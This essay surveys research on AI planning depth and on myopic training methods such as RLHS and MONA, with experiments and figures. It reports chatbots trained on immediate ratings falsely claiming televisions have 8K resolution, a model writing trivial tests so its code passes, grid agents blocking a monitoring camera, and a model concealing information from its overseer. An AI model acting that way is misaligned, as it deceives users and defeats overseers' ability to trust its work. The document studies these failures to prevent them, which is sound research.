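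A single step of lookahead is enough to solve problems on which every purely score-based agent gets nothing (Proposition 3.3). In the world built for Proposition 3.1, an agent that adds the next reward to the present one calculates 0 for a and M for b, so it chooses b.

All three propositions are correct about the worst case, but the ones on greedy choice and beam search depend on the score being unrelated to long-run value. The Bellman equation implies that greedy choice is optimal when the score is the true long-run value of each act. An approximate value still limits the loss. If the score is always within 0.1 of the true value, the agent loses at most 0.2 on any one choice and at most 2 over ten choices. The large loss in Proposition 3.1 can't happen in that case, because the score would be much higher for b than for a.

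Lookahead fails in the same way when the reward lies just beyond its horizon, as any truncated calculation can. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues work out how much it can lose. When all rewards are at most R and the task has H steps, an agent that counts the next k rewards can lose at least

R × (H − 1)/(k + 1), rounded down to a whole number of rewards

With 21 steps and k = 3, that is five rewards. The propositions therefore show that any agent with a limited view can fail if the scores it uses at the edge of that view are uninformative. They don't separate agents that plan from agents that merely reason.

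That language models are greedy in this sense is an assumption. In the experiments, the surrounding program made them greedy by having them score each link and taking the highest. A model that writes a page of reasoning before it chooses can work through the consequences, noting for example that the story's setting has a mayor but the question is about the author. Wang and colleagues treat such reasoning as another form of step-by-step scoring. Some of it may be, but this has to be tested on particular models. Their main analysis used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the largest systems they compared included GPT-4o. Both models were released in 2024.

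### Searching before every step

FLARE adds the missing lookahead from outside. Before each act, the language model proposes up to eight candidates. The program then runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. Its rule for choosing which branch to explore next is to take the act with the highest

Q + c × √( log N / (n + 1) )

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have passed through the act, n is their number, N is the number that have passed through the state, and c is a constant. The second term is large for acts that the program has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling on one act too soon. The language model compares the simulated paths and scores each as a whole, and the program passes that score back to every act along the path. The agent then takes the act with the best average and searches again from the new state.

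FLARE improved scores substantially. On questions that mostly need two to four steps, the 8-billion-parameter model with FLARE scored 58.1 per cent, against 58.2 per cent for GPT-4o with greedy choice. In the other agent design, it scored 73.9 per cent against GPT-4o's 68.6. Most of the remaining failures were of another kind, such as looping or stopping too soon.

Part of FLARE's improvement over the lookahead method may come from how it judges paths rather than from its greater depth. FLARE looks one step further, but it also explores more paths and has the model judge each one as a whole instead of adding up step scores. A path that ends at the wrong mayor may look wrong as a whole even though each of its links looked reasonable.

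FLARE also depends on being able to simulate the results of actions. In a knowledge graph, the program can look up exactly where every link leads. But an agent managing a vending machine has to guess how customers will respond to a higher price, and if its guesses are wrong, the search can give a bad plan a high score.

Wang and colleagues' last experiment suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of searching ahead. In ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, an agent does chores by choosing one action at a time, and some plausible actions make the chore impossible. An agent that alternates between writing a thought and acting completed 61.3 per cent of the chores. With FLARE, it completed 77.8 per cent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which thinks in writing before it acts but runs no separate search, completed 77.4 per cent, a difference from FLARE of less than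 one chore on a test of 200. The trained agent had presumably learned which early actions tend to end badly, much as temporal-difference learning carries value back from later steps to earlier ones, so it no longer needed to search for them each time.

### What a network works out before it acts

Researchers can also look inside a network for signs of planning. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhymed couplets. When the first line ended with "grab it", internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, even though the model produces text one word or part of a word at a time and could have written most of that line before choosing a rhyme.

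When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". When they inserted the one for "green", it usually wrote a line that ended in "green". So the planned final word was shaping the words before it. The output alone would not have shown this, because it looked like the work of a writer who chose each word without planning ahead.

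Chess is a clearer case, since the best move often depends on later ones. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's neural network with the program's search switched off, so that it chose each move in one pass. They altered the network's activity one square at a time on tactical puzzles. Altering the activity at the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually large effect on which move the network chose. A simple statistical model given the network's activity could also identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

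In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, a box pushed into a corner stays there for good, so a careless first push can make a level impossible. *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) examined a network trained only by trial and error. The network solved more levels when given a few extra cycles of computation before its first move. It sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, apparently to gain time, and did so less when given the extra cycles. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) showed that researchers can read from such a network's activity which way it will push each box, and can make it follow another route by changing that activity.

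These experiments are strong evidence that a network can choose one step at a time and still take later steps into account. The score it gives its next move can already reflect the moves that follow. But the networks planned only a short way ahead, by one line of verse or a couple of turns in chess. The chess and Sokoban networks had also practised a single game with fixed rules an enormous number of times, which an agent in a new business has not.

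### Measuring depth in current models

In late 2026, most tests of the strongest models still judged finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. As with OpenAI's research tasks, a model could fall short because of poor judgment, missing background or careless execution as easily as from a lack of foresight.

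The experiments on people suggest a more direct method. A researcher could give an agent the complete rules of an unfamiliar game in which the first move leads into one of two branches. Both branches give the same rewards for k steps, then one gives a larger reward at the next step. The researcher would then move the larger reward to the other branch and check whether the agent's first move changes. If the agent chooses the branch with the larger reward 95 per cent of the time when k is 5 but only 52 per cent when k is 20, its planning depth in that game lies somewhere in between. Using a new game for every trial would keep the agent from relying on values it had already learned.

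An agent that can write and run programs complicates this test. Given the complete rules and a manageable number of states, it could write code that solves the game by backward induction and so choose correctly with k at 1,000, even if the language model itself could plan only a few steps ahead. For such an agent, depth is a serious limit mainly where nobody can write down the rules, as with the customers at the vending machine. There the agent has to rely on a guessed or learned model of the world, and the errors in its predictions grow with each further step.

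## Training AI systems on near-term feedback

An AI agent that can plan many steps ahead may still neglect distant consequences if its training never rewards it for them. Developers often train on feedback that arrives within seconds of an act because it is plentiful and easy to collect, and any resulting neglect is unintended. Some safety researchers have proposed deliberately shortening the period over which consequences affect an agent's reward, so that training can't teach it long schemes for raising that reward.

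### Ratings given before the outcome

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People usually compare answers right after reading them, so they have to guess how well any advice will work.

Advice influences how well people expect it to turn out, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making people more hopeful about bad advice. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and rates the conversation 3 out of 5. If the chatbot claims that one of them has 8K resolution, the customer buys it happily and gives a 5. Training on these ratings makes the false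 claim more likely, even though it leaves the customer with the wrong television.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem as a difference between two estimates of the same long-range utility U:

foresight value = expected U, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given what a simulator predicts will happen

A flattering description can raise the foresight value without changing the television, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way, because the simulator doesn't take the description as input. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences of the advice and show them to the rater before asking for a rating.

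### Ratings given after a simulated outcome

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and the choice of an online course. In the shopping task, the chatbot has a full table of three products and their features, and the customer has to ask about the features. A language model plays the customer during training. It talks to the chatbot, decides whether to buy, and picks which of two conversations it preferred. For hindsight training, it makes that choice only after it is shown how the purchase turned out. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

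They measured actual benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.8.

After training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. Satisfaction rose during training while benefit fell. After training on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and benefit was 0.18. In one example, none of the three televisions on offer had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings described two of them as 8K, while the model trained on hindsight ratings correctly stated that none were.

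The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on a newer small model, Llama-3-8B. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

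| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see almost no difference between the chatbots and would slightly prefer the worse one. Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would on average have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0.

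This is good evidence that immediate ratings can mislead training, but the size of the effect may not carry over to real customers. The participants spent no money of their own and were shopping for features that the researchers had chosen. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. It would have to simulate years of events, each conditional on earlier ones, to rate career advice in hindsight.

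Liang and colleagues partly answer the worry about inaccurate simulators. Training with a bad simulator can still lead a chatbot to give bad advice, but the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving the customer about what will happen. When they used the small chatbot's own base model as the simulator, its predictions were less accurate, but customers' average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They also show that the usual bound on truncated lookahead applies to ratings, so the consequences that raters don't see matter less the longer the simulation runs.

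### Recommending for clicks or for return visits

Recommendation systems learn from even quicker feedback, such as clicks and viewing time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to encourage users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed randomly chosen users videos in which celebrities urged them to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in this group and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

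Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content. The campaign provided evidence that these users liked such content, so the system then recommended more of it. The platform wanted people to sleep, but its recommendation system was learning from what they watched.

A platform can also rank its recommendations by their effect on a later outcome. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tried this on the job-matching service Wantedly Visit. Recruiters there see a ranked list of candidates, and a match occurs when a recruiter writes to a candidate and the candidate replies. The old system ranked candidates by their probability of matching, so it favoured people who already had plenty of matches. People with very few were much more likely to leave the service.

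The new ranking added a bonus for candidates whom recruiters had contacted fewer than three times recently, if a match was reasonably likely. The bonus shrank each time a candidate appeared near the top of a list. Suppose, with invented figures, that a popular candidate scores 0.30 and a neglected one scores 0.20. A bonus of 0.15 puts the neglected candidate ahead. If the bonus falls by a tenth with each list, it is about 0.05 after ten lists, and the popular candidate leads again.

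For four weeks in late 2025, about 3,000 recruiters used each ranking. The researchers counted how many users who had logged in during the previous four weeks did not return during the test. The odds of leaving were 4.3 per cent lower with the new ranking, but if the rankings were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 13 per cent of the time. Matches were 5.4 per cent higher, which could also be chance. The experiment found no sign that the new ranking reduced immediate matches, and only weak evidence that it kept people on the service.

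The design made a real effect hard to detect. Ute and colleagues randomly assigned recruiters rather than users, so about 14,000 users appeared on lists of both kinds. The bonus also relied on another proxy, the number of recent messages from recruiters. An extra message may keep people who leave because nobody writes to them, but it probably won't keep those who get few messages because they have lost interest and let their profiles go stale. Keeping more users also isn't always good for them, since somebody who stops logging in to a job site may have found a job.

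*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports clearer results from a much larger test, a two-month experiment at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. A ranking that accounted for later return visits raised clicks on revisited content by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent, depending on the measure. The increase was larger over seven days than on the same day. Training on this slower signal thus increased what Pinterest measured, though more return visits don't necessarily mean that people are better off.

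Some quick signals predict later use much better than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined people who had barely been using a platform, about 4 per cent of whom became regular users. When the analysis controlled for how much content people had been shown, several shallow kinds of engagement changed from good signs to bad ones, or the reverse, while saving content and engaging with it in depth remained good signs. Someone who scrolls past more items has more chances to click, so a raw count of clicks may partly measure how much the system showed them.

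### An agent trained one step at a time

Safety researchers have a different reason to train on near-term signals, which is that a short horizon removes the reward for long schemes. Leike and co-authors discussed myopic reinforcement learning in 2018, and in 2021 Holtman described an agent that plans only N steps ahead. A short horizon also removes the reward for useful preparation. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the agent's training short-sighted and getting the foresight from an overseer.

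In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the act a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

With MONA, it learns to maximise

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 removes the value of the next state from the training target. The overseer's approval takes its place, as a judgement of how much the act will help with the rest of the task. An ordinary learner estimates the value of the next state from the rewards it later receives, including any it obtains by trickery, whereas the overseer predicts how useful the act will be without waiting for the outcome.

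During training, the agent attempts the whole task. The training program then splits the attempt into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and adjusts the agent's choice at each step using only that step's total. A reward at step 5 therefore does not affect what the agent learns to do at step 4.

If the overseer's approval equals the true value of the next state, the agent learns to act optimally, as it would with the best potential in reward shaping. If the approval equals the value of the next state assuming a certain expert takes over from there, the agent does at least as well as that expert. MONA can therefore do better than copying a person, but how much better depends on the approval.

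### Why a two-step trick earns nothing

One experiment shows how MONA removes the reward for a scheme. A language model first writes ten tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the program depends mainly on how many of these tests it passes. To simplify the figures, suppose any set of correct tests earns 0.1, and the program passes 60 per cent of a thorough set and all of a trivial one.

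| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward across steps, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it uses only the reward for that step, which is 0.1 whether or not the tests are trivial, so trivial tests have no advantage. The overseer doesn't have to notice the trick or even know that it exists.

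Farquhar and colleagues prove a general form of this result. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, so MONA would not have stopped the chatbot from lying about televisions.

The researchers ran the programming experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. It was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write the same easy test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained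 with MONA received less training reward but passed more of a separate set of thorough tests.

In another experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to conceal information from its overseer, while MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

The last experiment used a longer task in a much simpler world. On a four-by-four grid, an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the task ends when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01. An agent that blocks the camera's view with one box can get both boxes into the hole before the task ends. An honest solution that takes 6 steps would earn 0.94 points, while a 20-step version of the trick would earn 1.80.

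*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final results from the data that the MONA researchers released. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning used the trick 91.5 per cent of the time and solved the task as intended 7.7 per cent. Agents trained with MONA never used the trick and solved the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent stopped doing it. So failing to discover the trick doesn't fully explain why the other MONA agents didn't use it.

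They then varied the training horizon. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. But when the researchers added random errors to the approval, very short-sighted agents often failed at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon helped them. Even with large errors, some horizon let the agents do well without blocking the camera. When blocking it took more boxes, a longer horizon was safe. A short horizon protects the designer from errors in the reward here, much as it protected a planner from errors in its model of the world in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. But a designer rarely knows how many steps the shortest trick takes.

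These experiments test the mechanism well because the researchers could define the trick and count how often it occurred. They are weaker evidence about real work because the language model tasks had only two steps, and the approval in the grid experiment came from a program that had already worked out the intended solution.

### Whether the overseer should see the outcome

Liang and colleagues make ratings more accurate by showing raters an outcome, while Farquhar and colleagues warn overseers against using outcomes. In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, a fixed copy of the model completed the task after each act, and approval for the act depended on the result. Reward hacking returned, even though the agent was still learning one step at a time. Approval based on results lets the later reward affect how the agent learns from the earlier act, which splitting the record into steps was meant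 to prevent.

Whether to rely on a prediction or the observed outcome depends on which the agent can influence. A shopping chatbot can change what the customer believes but not whether the television has 8K resolution, so the outcome is the safer guide. The agent on the grid can block the camera and corrupt the record of the outcome, so a prediction made beforehand is safer. An AI financial adviser that also wrote its clients' account statements could distort both their first impressions and the reported returns, so they would need an independent record of the money.

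Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not prevent the chatbot's kind of deception. They propose combining it with methods that help people judge individual acts, arguing that a trick within a single step is usually easier to detect than one spread over several. The steps must be small enough for people to judge. If the programming model had written its tests and its program in a single step, MONA would have rewarded the trivial tests just as ordinary training did. Even with two steps, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and MONA would not discourage this.

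### When the overseer can't see the point

An overseer can't approve of a good plan without seeing why it is good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. They reply that the reward in Go is winning, so a surprising move that wins must be good. When the reward is only a proxy, a surprising plan that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit an error in the proxy, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

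The overseer doesn't have to be able to carry out the plan, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. It can also get help, for example by setting up a prediction market on how well each act will turn out. But traders who spotted a trick would bet that it would score well and might not tell the overseer about it, so better forecasts of the reward can make the overseer's approval worse.

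A developer would probably train another model to give the approval, since people can't judge millions of steps. Heath tried this on the camera task, using simple classifiers that estimated whether an act would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it solved the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. The result doesn't show whether longer training would make such agents competent or bring the trick back.

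An agent may also pursue long-range goals that its latest training never rewarded, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, citing a 2020 critique of myopic training by Richard Ngo. One-step rewards don't prevent an agent from thinking ahead, just as writing one word at a time doesn't prevent a language model from choosing a rhyme in advance. If a model already has its own goal from earlier training, MONA gives it no new reason to scheme for that goal but doesn't remove the goal.

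The loss of performance is the main practical objection. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not recommend training current systems with MONA, which they developed mainly for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They thought the possible harm from current systems was still limited, and advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. Training an agent against an imperfect monitor can teach it to evade the monitor.

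Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI emphasised the demand for agents with long-term objectives, and this demand makes that loss harder to accept. MONA allows long projects, since an overseer can approve an action because they expect it to be useful next year. But a firm that wants an AI system to run a business could instead train it in simulation, rewarding it for the year's profit. The firm would then not need an overseer who could judge each decision, and the system could discover profitable strategies, possibly including frauds, that nobody at the firm had thought of.
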